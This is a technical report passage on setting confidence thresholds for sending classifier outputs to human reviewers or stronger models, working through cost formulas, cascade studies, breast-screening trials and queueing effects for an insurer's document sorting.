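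Reviewers' mistakes affect the two thresholds very differently. If reviewers are right 98 percent of the time, the limit for accepting a no rises only from a 1 percent chance of error to 1.1 percent, but reviewing a yes is never worthwhile. Even when the model is only 50 percent sure of a yes, accepting it costs 1.5 on average, while a review costs 1 + 0.02 × 51.5, or 2.03, because reviewers sometimes overrule a correct yes and turn it into a miss. They would have to be right just over 99 percent of the time before reviewing any yes paid off. Reviewers who know what a miss costs will probably lean towards yes, so the insurer should measure their two error rates separately.

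### Accept, review or reject

The same rule can be written as two cutoffs on q. With perfect reviewers, the organisation reviews a case when

c_h / L_miss < q < 1 − c_h / L_false

It accepts a no below this zone and a yes above it. At the costs above, the zone runs from 0.01 to 0.67. *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge* (Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) derives these cutoffs for a small model on a device that can pass cases to a larger model or a specialist. If both errors cost the same, the zone is symmetric around 0.5 and the rule becomes Chow's.

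A more expensive review narrows the zone from both sides. It disappears when the review cost reaches

L_miss × L_false / (L_miss + L_false)

which is 300/103, or 2.91, in this example. Above that price, the best policy is to answer yes whenever q is above 3/103, or about 3 percent, and never to review. So when misses are expensive, an organisation can also reduce its losses by changing the answers it accepts.

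Experiments by Moothedath and colleagues suggest how much of the gain can come from that change alone. They tested a method that learns both cutoffs as cases arrive, with the cost of a miss set at 1 and the cost of a false alarm at 0.7. Its costs were up to 55 percent lower than those of a method that learns a single threshold, though it helped only slightly at detecting phishing websites. The gain was largest when sending a case for review cost 0.6. With a calibrated model, the formula allows no reviews when a review costs more than 0.41, so most of that gain probably came from predicting yes more readily.

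Murić and Minton simulated a two-cutoff rule with calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. For each of three score distributions, they tried 900 pairs of cutoffs on 10,000 cases and repeated each simulation 100 times. They measured results mainly by F1, which combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true yes cases found. In the balanced distribution, where half the scores cluster near 0 and half near 1, the best F1 was about 0.93 with 20 percent of cases reviewed, compared with about 0.88 without review. Further review helped less and less. When 70 percent of the scores clustered near 0, reaching the same F1 took considerably more review.

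If only accuracy counts, the best cases to review are those with q closest to 0.5. On the balanced scores, reviewing 20 percent of cases this way puts the cutoffs at about 0.18 and 0.82. Because F1 ignores correct no answers, using it as the target can lower the best range of q to review. Murić and Minton left unequal costs to future work, but on their scores, costs of 100, 3 and 1 would send reviewers about half of all cases, including nearly every one that the model would have answered no.

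### The Columbia River study

Yu and colleagues applied the rule to their Columbia River model, which predicts whether the water at The Dalles is warmer than 18°C. The model combines three methods based on decision trees. It uses the weather at Portland's airport and river flow measurements, but neither the water temperature nor the date. They trained it on August to November days before 2011, used 488 days from 2011 to 2014 for calibration, and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards.

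The costs were again 100, 3 and 1, a ratio that was illustrative rather than measured. The reviewers were simulated, and in the main comparison they were always right. The model alone was right on 92.7 percent of test days. The published costs imply that it made 30 misses and 58 false alarms.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, yes above 50 percent | 0% | 2.63 |
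| Review every day | 100% | 1.00 |
| Model alone, cutoff adjusted to the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Six-signal error predictor | 44% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule on the model's confidence | 31% | 0.416 |

Adjusting the cutoff removed more than three quarters of the model's cost without any reviewers. Chow's rule then saved another 0.18 a day.

The error predictor used confidence along with other signals, such as disagreement between models and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but cost more, mainly because it sent more days to review. A threshold at a 1 percent chance of error requires accurate estimates of very small risks, and the predictor was trained on only 1,195 days, which included about 98 errors.

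The published figures imply that the predictor's reviews caught all 30 misses, which are the expensive errors, but only 7 of the 58 false alarms. The model was already right on 93 percent of the reviewed days because most of them were safe, which is why the break-even reviewer accuracy is 93 percent. The predictor reviewed 44 percent of days and caught 42 percent of errors, so by number of errors caught it did no better than choosing days at random.

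The savings disappeared when the simulated reviewers were right only 70 percent of the time, and the predictor's policy cost 1.994 a day. Changing the rule to account for their mistakes lowered the cost to 1.563, still far more than the 0.596 for adjusting the cutoff without review.

The predictor did better with some other models, with a lower cost than Chow's rule on six of twelve. But a simpler correction, which recalibrated confidence using the predicted answer as an extra input, did about as well on average. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from calibrating yes and no answers separately, which the insurer could do for its payment labels without collecting new signals. The river task was also fairly easy, since a model that used only the month was right on 94.1 percent of days.

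Yu and colleagues then applied the model unchanged to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34 to 83 percent of days. Chow's rule escalated only 8 to 36 percent of days and was never the cheapest policy, because the model's confidence stayed high on rivers it had not been trained on. The researchers had also added a safeguard that treats any day unlike the training data as having at least a 50 percent chance of error. The safeguard flagged every day at every station, so with perfect reviewers the policy that used it cost exactly 1 a day. It was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations.

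That result shows the value of a fallback, but the safeguard couldn't identify the days that most needed review. When the researchers fixed the share of days reviewed at 50 percent and used reviewers who were 95 percent accurate, the six-signal policy cost 1.773 a day and Chow's rule 1.778, against 1.865 with no review. An organisation that can't review everything at a new site needs labels from that site first.

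### The most a review can be worth

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, calculate the review price at which escalation stops saving money:

break-even price = (error cost without review − error cost with review) / escalated share

On the Columbia River, reviewing the 31 percent of days selected by Chow's rule reduced the average cost of errors from 0.596 to 0.106 per day. The reviews would have lowered the total cost if each one cost less than about 1.58.

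Singh and colleagues tested escalation on 15 datasets in which one class is rarer and worse to miss, such as fraud or equipment failure. They used conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. A case goes to a person if the set contains both answers or neither. With one cutoff for both classes, the set included the right answer for only 30.5 percent of cases in the rarer class, although the target was 90 percent overall. A separate cutoff for each class raised that share to 92.2 percent. For failures in lorries' air pressure systems, which made up 1.7 percent of records, the share rose from under 1 percent to about 90 percent.

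With a false alarm cost of 1, the break-even review price rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss went from 5 to 50. The higher figure is a poor guide to what a review is worth, because answering yes without a review never costs more than 1. Moothedath and colleagues' formula puts the most a review can be worth at 50/51, or 0.98. The benchmark compared escalation with an automatic cutoff that depends on accurate probabilities, so a high break-even price may mean only that this cutoff let too many misses through. The benchmark paper also gives two different average costs for the cutoff, 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another.

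### More than two labels

With many document types, the cost of a mistake depends on both the true type and the type the model chose. Moothedath and colleagues extend their rule to this case. For each possible label, the software calculates an expected cost by multiplying the probability of every other type by the cost of that mistake and adding the results. It picks the label with the lowest expected cost and escalates the document if that cost is higher than the price of a review.

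Suppose that treating a quotation as a receipt costs the insurer $60 on average and any other mistake costs $5. Leaving aside the clerks' own errors, two pages that look like receipts could turn out as follows:

| | First page | Second page |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of receipt | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Probability of quotation | 0.06 | 0 |
| Probability of invoice | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Expected cost of the label "receipt" | $3.80 | $1.50 |
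| Decision with $2 reviews | Escalate | Accept |

The first page goes to a clerk even though the model is more confident about it, so no threshold on confidence alone could produce both decisions. The method needs a calibrated probability for every type and a cost for every possible mistake. Twenty types allow 380 different mistakes, so the insurer would probably estimate costs for a few groups of mistakes.

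### One threshold per label under an accuracy target

Separate thresholds can also save reviews when all errors count equally. Charalampakos and colleagues prove that, for the set of thresholds that meets the target with the fewest reviews, the model's chance of error minus the reviewer's is the same at every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the organisation could remove the same number of errors with fewer reviews by moving some from one label to another. If confidence is calibrated for each label and reviewers are equally accurate on all labels, that condition gives one shared threshold. Separate thresholds help when a score of 0.90 corresponds to a different chance of error for invoices than for receipts.

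The researchers also give an exact way to find the thresholds on a labelled sample. Suppose the sample has 500 documents labelled as invoices and 500 labelled as receipts, the clerks are perfect, and a 95 percent target allows 50 errors in total. For each label, the insurer counts the reviews and the remaining errors at every threshold. The table shows four:

| Threshold | Invoices reviewed | Invoice errors left | Receipts reviewed | Receipt errors left |
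|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 120 | 30 | 120 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 16 | 200 | 7 |

The search combines each invoice option with each receipt option, which gives 16 pairs. Eight pairs leave 50 errors or fewer. Of these, the one that needs the fewest reviews uses a threshold of 0.90 for invoices and no threshold for receipts. It takes 120 reviews and leaves 50 errors. A shared threshold would have to be about 0.86 and would take about 190 reviews, many of them on receipts that the model had labelled correctly.

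With twenty labels, there are far too many combinations to list. The search therefore adds one label at a time and, for each number of errors, keeps only the combination with the fewest reviews. It also discards any combination that has more errors and more reviews than another. The result is still exact for the sample. If clerks make mistakes, the insurer adds their errors on the reviewed documents to each error count.

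Charalampakos and colleagues tried separate thresholds on four text classification tasks, passing uncertain cases to a larger model instead of a person. On film reviews, the two models together matched the larger model's 90 percent accuracy at 82 percent lower computing cost. On news topics, they matched its 78 percent accuracy but cut the computing cost by only 16 percent. On fake news, they reached 88 percent accuracy, two points below the larger model. The researchers compared their method with other routing systems but not with a single threshold on the same scores, so the results don't show how much the separate thresholds contributed.

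Using more thresholds also requires more labels, because the argument PAC labelling uses to guard against a threshold that passes by luck applies only to a single threshold. The insurer can choose the thresholds on half of its labelled sample, then use the other half to check, with an upper confidence bound, that together they meet the target.

The exact search limits only the total number of errors, so most of them may fall in one group. An organisation that owes every group the same reliability needs a separate target for each. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) studies this problem for a multilingual classifier. A shared threshold exceeded the 90 percent target for languages with plenty of training data but missed it for harder ones. Setting a threshold for each language met the target everywhere, but the share of texts that people had to review differed widely between languages.

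### Breast screening in practice

In breast screening, a missed cancer can delay treatment, while a false alarm causes anxiety and sometimes an unnecessary invasive procedure. Many programmes use double reading to limit both errors, but *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that most images show no cancer and radiologists are in short supply.

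In Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist read examinations with a low or intermediate AI risk score and two read those with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. No woman received a result from the software alone. The extra review depended on the risk of cancer, not on the uncertainty of the software's prediction, so even an examination scored as almost certainly cancerous went to two radiologists.

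*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard double reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups, and radiologists' reading workload was 44 percent lower with AI. Gommers and colleagues published results for about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms.

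The radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's findings while they read, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing those findings and how much from choosing between one reader and two.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a threshold only to guard against misses. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. An examination that either radiologist had flagged still went to the conference if its score was low.

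## Choosing the model, and trying a stronger one before the reviewer

Each model has its own cheapest threshold, so the insurer has to find it for every candidate before comparing costs. A model's total cost per document is its price plus the cost of the reviews it still needs, c_m + e·c_h. The next table compares four candidates under the 95 percent target, using the worked example's clerks and family of score curves. The accuracies are invented, and the first three prices fall within the range of late 2026 list prices.

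| Base accuracy | Model cost | Threshold | Escalated share | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $0.00075 | 0.843 | 37.9% | $0.76 |
| 90% | $0.02 | 0.851 | 23.3% | $0.49 |
| 94% | $0.06 | 0.825 | 4.9% | $0.16 |
| 95% | $0.20 | 0 | 0% | $0.20 |

The lowest-priced model has the highest total cost because clerks have to read more than a third of its documents. The most accurate model isn't the best buy either. That could be the 94 percent model with 3,500 extra reasoning tokens per document, but at $40 per million, those tokens would cost $140 per thousand documents and save $98 in reviews.

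A 95 percent model is still worth up to $0.47 more per document to the insurer than its current one, because it removes the whole review bill. That figure changes little under other assumptions. With a safety margin based on 2,000 labels, the 95 percent model would need about 4 percent of documents reviewed and the current model 29 percent, a difference of $0.50 per document. If the insurer priced errors at $20 and used a threshold of 0.88 for both models, the better one would be worth up to $0.52 more.

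Once the insurer has a labelled sample, testing another model is cheap because the same labels work for every model. Running 2,000 documents through a model that costs $0.06 per document costs $120. If the insurer tries many models, it should check the one it picks on documents it left out of the comparison.

### One large model or a cascade

A cascade is meant to avoid paying for the strong model on every case. Zellinger and Thomson tested whether the saving justifies the extra errors. They used the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and assigned a dollar cost to each system's model calls, wrong answers and running time. Reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others. On average, they still had the lower total cost once an error cost more than $0.20, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as $0.01.

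In each cascade, a model without reasoning answered first and then judged whether its own answer was right. If its confidence fell below a threshold, the question went to Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The researchers set the threshold on 250 questions and tested it on another 250. When waiting cost nothing, Qwen3 alone generally beat the cascades once an error cost more than $0.10. Because the first model answered faster, that break-even error cost rose to $10 when waiting cost $30 an hour, and to $1,000 at $600 an hour. For an insurer sorting claims overnight, waiting would cost almost nothing.

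The break-even price is low because model calls cost so little. Suppose a strong model costs $0.06 a document, and a model that costs $0.015 goes first and handles 70 percent of documents alone. The cascade costs $0.015 + 0.30 × $0.06, or $0.033 a document, which saves $0.027. If it makes two more errors per thousand documents than the strong model, at $20 each, those errors cost $0.04 a document, which is more than the cascade saves.

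One cascade was an exception. With Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, the cascade beat Qwen3 alone in most of the scenarios tested, including some where an error cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was better at recognising its own mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson prove a formula that shows why this matters:

cascade's error rate = (1 − s) × w₁ + s × w₂ + Cov(passed on, second model wrong) − Cov(passed on, first model wrong)

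Here s is the share of cases the first model passes on, and w₁ and w₂ are the two models' error rates over all cases. The first two terms give the error rate if the first model passed on cases at random. The covariances measure how concentrated each model's errors are among the cases the first model passes on.

Suppose the first model is wrong on 20 cases in 100 and passes 30 to the second model, including 15 of its errors. The covariance between its errors and passing a case on is 0.15 − 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.09. The second model would be wrong on 5 of the 100 cases, and 4 of those are among the 30, so its covariance is 0.04 − 0.30 × 0.05, or 0.025. Passing on 30 cases at random would leave an average of 15.5 errors per 100, while the cascade leaves 9.

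Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers in the experiment, which may have made its self-checks look better than they were, though Zellinger and Thomson expect this effect to be small. All six models date from 2024 and 2025 and have been replaced by newer ones, so the $0.10 figure is out of date. But a call to a strong model still costs cents, while the insurer's errors cost dollars, so Zellinger and Thomson's advice to use the most powerful model available for such work is still a sensible starting point.

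### Adding a stage before the clerks

The insurer could keep its current model, pass the doubtful documents to a stronger one, and send clerks only what the stronger model is also unsure about. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, give the expected cost of a cascade by charging for every model that ran. With two models and a clerk, it is

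cost per document = c₁ + s₁·c₂ + s₂·c_h

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two models, s₁ is the share of documents the first model passes on, and s₂ is the share that reaches a clerk.

At a threshold of 0.851, the current model escalates 233 of every thousand documents. Suppose a strong model with 95 percent base accuracy is confident about 40 percent of those 233 and gets 98 percent of the ones it is confident about right, the same rate as the clerks. System accuracy then stays at 95 percent, and clerks review 140 documents per thousand instead of 233. The next table gives the cost per document at two prices for the strong model.

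| Arrangement | Strong model at $0.06 | Strong model at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, then clerks | $0.49 | $0.49 |
| Current model, strong model, then clerks | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Strong model for everything, no clerks | $0.06 | $0.50 |

At $0.06, the extra stage saves $0.17 a document, but using the strong model for everything saves $0.43. The cascade is cheapest only at the higher price, which an insurer might pay for an agent that makes many calls per document.

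A simple test for adding a stage compares its cost with what it saves at the next one. If the final answers are equally accurate either way, the stage pays when

cost of the stage < share of cases it accepts × cost of the next stage

A model that costs $0.06 per document, placed before clerks who cost $2 per document, has to accept only 3 percent of the documents it sees to cover its cost. A $0.50 model would have to accept 25 percent. The current model, placed before a $0.06 model, would have to accept more than a third.

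This test can give the wrong answer when there are more than two stages. Elbakoury and colleagues show this with three models, A, B and C, that cost 1, 2 and 100 units a call. A accepts an easy 10 percent of cases and passes on the rest. B would answer those easy cases correctly too, but isn't confident enough to accept them. It accepts only another 80 percent of cases, and C answers whatever remains. A fails the test, because it costs 1 and appears to save only 0.10 × 2. Yet the expected costs are

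with A: 1 + 0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 100 = 12.8

without A: 2 + 0.20 × 100 = 22

Without A, each case it accepts would go through B to C and cost 102 units, not the 2 units the test assumes. If one unit is two cents, C costs the same as one of the insurer's clerks, and removing A raises the cost per document from about $0.26 to $0.44.

A stage that fails the test is sometimes a waste. If A accepted nothing and B accepted 99 percent of cases, the cascade would cost 4 with A and 3 without it. The safe method is to calculate the cascade's total cost with and without the stage on a labelled sample.

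The sample also has to show how each model does on the cases that reach it. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a first model that answers the easy half of cases correctly and passes the hard half to a second model. The second model is right on every easy case but only 20 percent of hard ones, or 60 percent overall. Using the second model's overall accuracy would predict that the system is right 80 percent of the time, but the true figure is 60 percent. Cost estimates can be wrong in the same way if the hard cases are longer. In another of their examples, sending 2 percent of requests to a model that costs 25 times as much appears to make the system 17 times cheaper than using that model for every request. If those requests are 100 times as long as the others, the system is only about 1.5 times cheaper.

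Some cascades accept an answer when it passes an automatic check instead of a confidence threshold. For an invoice, software can check that the date is valid and the total is a number. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that a wrong account number or an invented date would pass. An insurer using such checks should measure the error rate among accepted answers.

When the insurer decides whether to call a second model, it has already paid for the first. It should therefore weigh the expected gain in accuracy against the full price of the second call, not the difference between the two prices. At the worked example's implied price of $15.50 an error, a $0.06 call with no further stage after it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct label by at least 0.06/15.50, or 0.39 percentage points. Using the $0.04 difference would lower that minimum to 0.26 points, and the insurer would make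 calls that cost more than they are worth.

### Setting the thresholds together

With two thresholds, many combinations meet the same target. Suppose that passing one more document to the strong model adds 0.04 correct labels on average. This costs an average of $0.26, which includes $0.06 for the call and a 10 percent chance of a $2 review. At the other threshold, one more review adds 0.10 correct labels and costs $2. Preventing an error therefore costs $6.50 at the first threshold and $20 at the second.

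The insurer should therefore use the strong model more and the clerks less. Sending 100 more documents to the strong model would add four correct labels and cost $26. Dropping 40 clerk reviews would lose four correct labels and save $80. Together, these changes would save $54 without changing accuracy.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proves the general result that when the thresholds are optimal and none is at an extreme, the ratio of expected accuracy gained to expected later cost is the same at each threshold. The later cost includes the next model and any stages the case may reach after that. In this report's terms, every threshold then has the same implied price of an error.

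The insurer can find the thresholds by running both models on its labelled sample and trying every pair. With 100 candidate values for each threshold, that makes 10,000 pairs. It then picks the cheapest pair that meets the target. Bouchard also tested a faster search that moves escalations towards the threshold with the better ratio. Its average accuracy was within 0.07 percentage points of the full search's on the data used for tuning and within 0.12 points on new data. As with separate thresholds for each label, the insurer should check the chosen pair on labelled documents it held back.

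### Whether more models help

Bouchard's main experiment tested how many models a cascade should have. He used eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, and five sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. He tried nine confidence scores. At each of 500 budgets, he chose the best models and thresholds on half the questions and tested them on the other half. He repeated this for 50 random splits.

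Cascades of up to two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate, on average, than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. This is partly because searching through more combinations overfits the tuning data.

The confidence scores also limit what a third model can add. When Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9 that depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five sets. The gains disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard a question was for all the models, even at the same AUROC, because the cascade then escalated many questions that the next model also got wrong. The real first-stage scores in the selected two-model cascades had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80.

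Any apparent conflict between Bouchard's results and Zellinger and Thomson's arises because they studied different questions. Bouchard fixed a budget for model calls, so a cascade could beat a single model by occasionally using one that was too expensive to use for every case. Zellinger and Thomson put a price on errors and didn't cap spending. The insurer's situation is closer to the second case because its reviews cost far more than its model calls. Bouchard's cascades also had no human stage, and a person may catch errors that all the models share.

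Even a two-model cascade can gain little accuracy when both models make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cascade in which Jev, the decision model described earlier, judged answers against a rubric and passed uncertain cases to a large language model. On seven panels of test cases, the cascade matched the best language model's accuracy at 6 to 47 percent of that model's cost. But even with thresholds chosen using the right answers, it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

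*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that in rubric judging, language models repeated 96 percent of Jev's confident wrong answers. It advises measuring how much the two models' errors overlap before building anything. As a rule of thumb, the second model can add little if the correlation between their errors is above 80 percent, and a cascade won't help if the first model is right less than 60 percent of the time. The insurer can get a firmer limit on what the second model can add by counting the cases in its labelled sample that the first model gets wrong and the second gets right, as it can for its clerks.

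### A cascade on 75,000 search queries

Kotte tested a cascade of two models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, on real search queries that people typed into a photo management system. The software had to turn each query, such as a camera model and an aperture, into a record with up to six fields. Of the 75,000 labelled queries, Kotte used 22,500 to calibrate the confidence score, 15,000 to choose the threshold and 37,500 to test the result.

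He measured compute as processing time on the same type of chip. The smaller model took 47.2 milliseconds per query and the larger one took 142.3, or 3.02 times as long. Accuracy, measured by F1 over all the fields, was 0.847 for the smaller model and 0.932 for the larger. The cascade's target was 0.91, about two points below the larger model's score.

Kotte reports that the cascade met the target at a cost of 2.08, where one unit is the cost of one call to the smaller model. Using the larger model throughout cost 3.02, so the cascade saved 31 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 27 to 35). Three other ways of choosing which queries to escalate cost 2.18 to 2.31 at the same accuracy.

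The saving is overstated because Kotte's formula charges an escalated query only for the larger model. The smaller model has to answer every query first, since the confidence score comes from its answer. Under his formula, a cost of 2.08 implies that the cascade escalated 1.08/2.02, or 53 percent, of queries. Charging those queries for both models gives

1 + 0.535 × 3.02 = 2.61

and the saving falls to about 13 percent. Kotte also reports costs for larger differences in price between the models. The same escalated share reproduces those figures exactly, which confirms how he calculated them.

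| Larger model's cost, relative to the smaller | Reported cost | Reported saving | Corrected cost | Corrected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.02 | 2.08 | 31% | 2.61 | 13% |
| 5 | 3.14 | 37% | 3.67 | 27% |
| 10 | 5.81 | 42% | 6.35 | 37% |

The corrected saving is the percentage of queries the smaller model keeps, 46.5 percent, minus the smaller model's cost as a percentage of the larger model's cost. The larger model costs 3.02 times as much, so the smaller model's cost is 33 percent of the larger model's, and the cascade only moderately exceeds the break-even point in the test for adding a stage. The correction matters less when the larger model is much more expensive than the smaller one.

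The ranking of the methods doesn't change, but the differences between them look more important. Escalating by token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, had a reported cost of 2.31. When the cost of both models is counted, this simpler score would save only about 2 percent, and every escalated query would take longer.

### When a person is the last stage

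Several designs place a person after two models. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar use a confidence threshold to decide whether the larger model should answer. They involve a person when uncertainty, measured by the spread of the estimated chance that an answer is right, exceeds a separate limit. They calibrate both quantities on about 100 labelled cases.

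They tested Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on four sets of exam questions. One test compared the accuracy gained per unit of cost with the gain from always switching to the larger model. When the larger model checked the smaller one's answers with a yes or no, the gain per unit of cost was 118 percent higher on easy science questions and 38 percent higher on harder ones. On two sets of medical questions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. When the smaller model checked its own answers, the gain per unit of cost was slightly lower on all four sets, though mostly within the margin of error.

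A yes-or-no check saves money because output tokens cost more than input tokens. It would save the insurer less, since most of its cost comes from reading the page. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, checking a label with a strong model would cost $0.04, and having the model produce its own would cost $0.06. If the insurer has the strong model read every document, it may as well have it produce the label.

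Fanconi and van der Schaar also simulated 1,000 questions arriving in sequence, with the thresholds adjusting to the answers people gave. The penalty for referring a question to a person was a tenth of the penalty for an error, the same ratio as the insurer's $2 reviews and $20 errors. The cascade had a lower total loss than either model alone with human referral on three of the four question sets. Its advantage was unclear on the fourth, a set of medical licensing questions. The loss doesn't include reviewer errors, so the results assume perfect reviewers.

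In December 2025, Hou, Park and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for technical questions in telecommunications. A small model near the user answers routine questions, a larger one in the cloud answers complex ones, and experts handle the rest. Their method minimises average processing cost subject to a guarantee on the automated answers, so it is closer to a reliability target than Fanconi and van der Schaar's weighted sum is.

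A case that is too hard for the first model may also be too hard for the larger one, and calling the larger model then wastes money. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) gives the first model a second, lower threshold. If the first model's confidence falls between the two thresholds, it passes the case to the larger model. If its confidence is below the lower one, it abstains without calling the larger model, which for the insurer would mean sending the document straight to a clerk.

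The study compared cascades with and without early abstention on six benchmarks, using 16 pairs of models. On average, early abstention cut model cost by 13.0 percent and the error rate by 5.0 percent, and raised the share of abstentions by 4.1 percentage points. The total loss, which weighs all three, fell by 2.2 percent. It fell by 7.3 percent on summarising news articles but rose by 2.0 percent on trivia questions. The gains came mostly where model calls were expensive and the penalty for abstaining was low.

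The insurer has the opposite prices, with cheap model calls and expensive reviews. Zellinger and colleagues describe a case where the final model abstains on 30 percent of questions and the first model can predict some of those abstentions. Letting the first model abstain early reduces model cost by 6.75 percent but raises the abstention rate to 31.5 percent. With a $0.06 model and $2 reviews, the same changes would save the insurer about $4 per thousand documents in model calls but add $30 in reviews.

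If the strong model's accepted labels are as accurate as the clerks', skipping that model saves money only when its chance of accepting the document is below c₂/c_h. That limit is 3 percent for a $0.06 model and 25 percent for a $0.50 one. Few documents are likely to fall below 3 percent, apart from photographs too blurred for any model to read.

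## Queues, drift and checks on unreviewed cases

The calculation so far uses a cost of $2 per review, however many documents are waiting. That is right in the long run, because the insurer can hire more clerks. But the number of clerks is fixed from week to week, so a slightly higher threshold can make claimants wait much longer.

### How waiting grows with the threshold

Suppose 1,000 documents arrive each working day and the team can review 250. The simplest queueing model treats the team as one fast reviewer and assumes that arrivals and review times vary at random. The average time from escalation to decision, in working days, is then

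1 / (reviews the team can do in a day − documents escalated in a day)

| Threshold | Escalated per day | Average number in the queue | Average time, eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.840 | 208 | 5 | 11 minutes |
| 0.851 | 233 | 14 | 28 minutes (1/17 of a day) |
| 0.855 | 245 | 49 | 96 minutes (1/5 of a day) |
| 0.857 | 250 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Raising the threshold from 0.851 to 0.855 gives the clerks 5 percent more work and more than triples the average time. Treating the team as one reviewer hardly changes the result here. For two clerks who each do 125 reviews a day, it gives 28 minutes, while the exact formula gives 29.

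The safety margin for sampling error makes the problem worse. With 2,000 labels, the insurer needs a threshold of about 0.872, which escalates 290 documents a day when the team can handle only 250. Even with 10,000 labels, it would escalate about 260. The insurer therefore has to base its staffing on the threshold that includes the margin.

Each extra review also delays the documents behind it. If n documents go to review each day, one more adds 250 / (250 − n)² days of waiting in total, which is 0.87 days when n is 233 and 10 days when n is 245. If a day's delay costs the insurer $0.50 a document, the last review costs $2.43 in the first case and $7 in the second, including the delay. An insurer that prices errors at $20 would choose a threshold of 0.88 if it had enough clerks, but with this team and this cost of delay, it should stop at about 0.851.

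Social media platforms have the same problem on a far larger scale. Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, used queueing theory and simulation to study how Facebook should run its human review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite company figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. They propose sending a post to review only if the expected harm of leaving it to the model outweighs the congestion the post would add to the queue, which they measure by the number of similar posts already waiting.

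### When capacity falls short

Suppose one of the two clerks is ill for a day. The other can review 125 of the 233 escalated documents, which leaves 108.

If those 108 wait, the full team will need more than six working days to catch up, because it has room for only 17 extra reviews a day. That delay may be acceptable for documents that nobody needs urgently.

The insurer can instead lower the threshold to 0.794 for the day and accept the model's labels on the 108 documents it would otherwise have escalated. The clerk then reviews the documents where review helps most, which Yu and colleagues prove is best when the number of reviews is fixed. System accuracy falls to 93.3 percent that day, adding 17 errors. If the clerk kept the usual threshold and took documents in order of arrival, the 108 left at the end of the day would include some of those with the lowest confidence, and accepting their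 labels would add 23 errors.

At $20 each, the 17 errors cost about $336, nearly the same as the $324 that overtime would cost at $3 a review. If the target applies to a month of 20 working days, one such day lowers the monthly figure by less than 0.1 points. The insurer should still record the loss, because lowering the threshold every busy day would in effect lower the target.

Software can also adjust the threshold continuously. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for a language model backed by experts who never err. The rule escalates a case when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of the future waiting it causes. In the paper's experiments, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and each period of waiting 0.03. Without any waiting, the confidence threshold would be 0.75. Because an expert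 is available to finish a case in only 35 percent of periods, the threshold never rises above 0.69, and it falls as the queue grows. The queue holds eight cases, and when it is full, the model's answer stands regardless of its confidence.

### When reliability changes too

Operators have reason to escalate fewer cases when a backlog builds up and more when the AI model becomes less reliable. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) combines both effects in one mathematical model. Its state consists of the number of cases waiting or under review and a reliability regime, which changes at random. Scores indicate expected loss correctly in the normal regime, but in a worse regime the same score goes with a higher expected loss.

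The best policy is a table of thresholds, one for each combination of backlog and regime. The paper sets its thresholds on the risk of error, so in terms of confidence the directions are reversed:

- The confidence threshold falls as the backlog grows, because each new review delays more cases.
- The confidence threshold rises when reliability worsens, provided that the extra risk of error outweighs the extra congestion. Wang and Rachev have to assume this condition, since a bad spell also makes each reviewer's time more valuable.

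The proof of the first result passes quickly over its main step, but Saketos and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a similar model.

A safety limit requires a minimum number of reviews in each regime. Wang and Rachev also show that if the average of those minimums, weighted by the time spent in each regime, exceeds the reviewers' capacity, every policy will either break the limit or let the queue grow forever.

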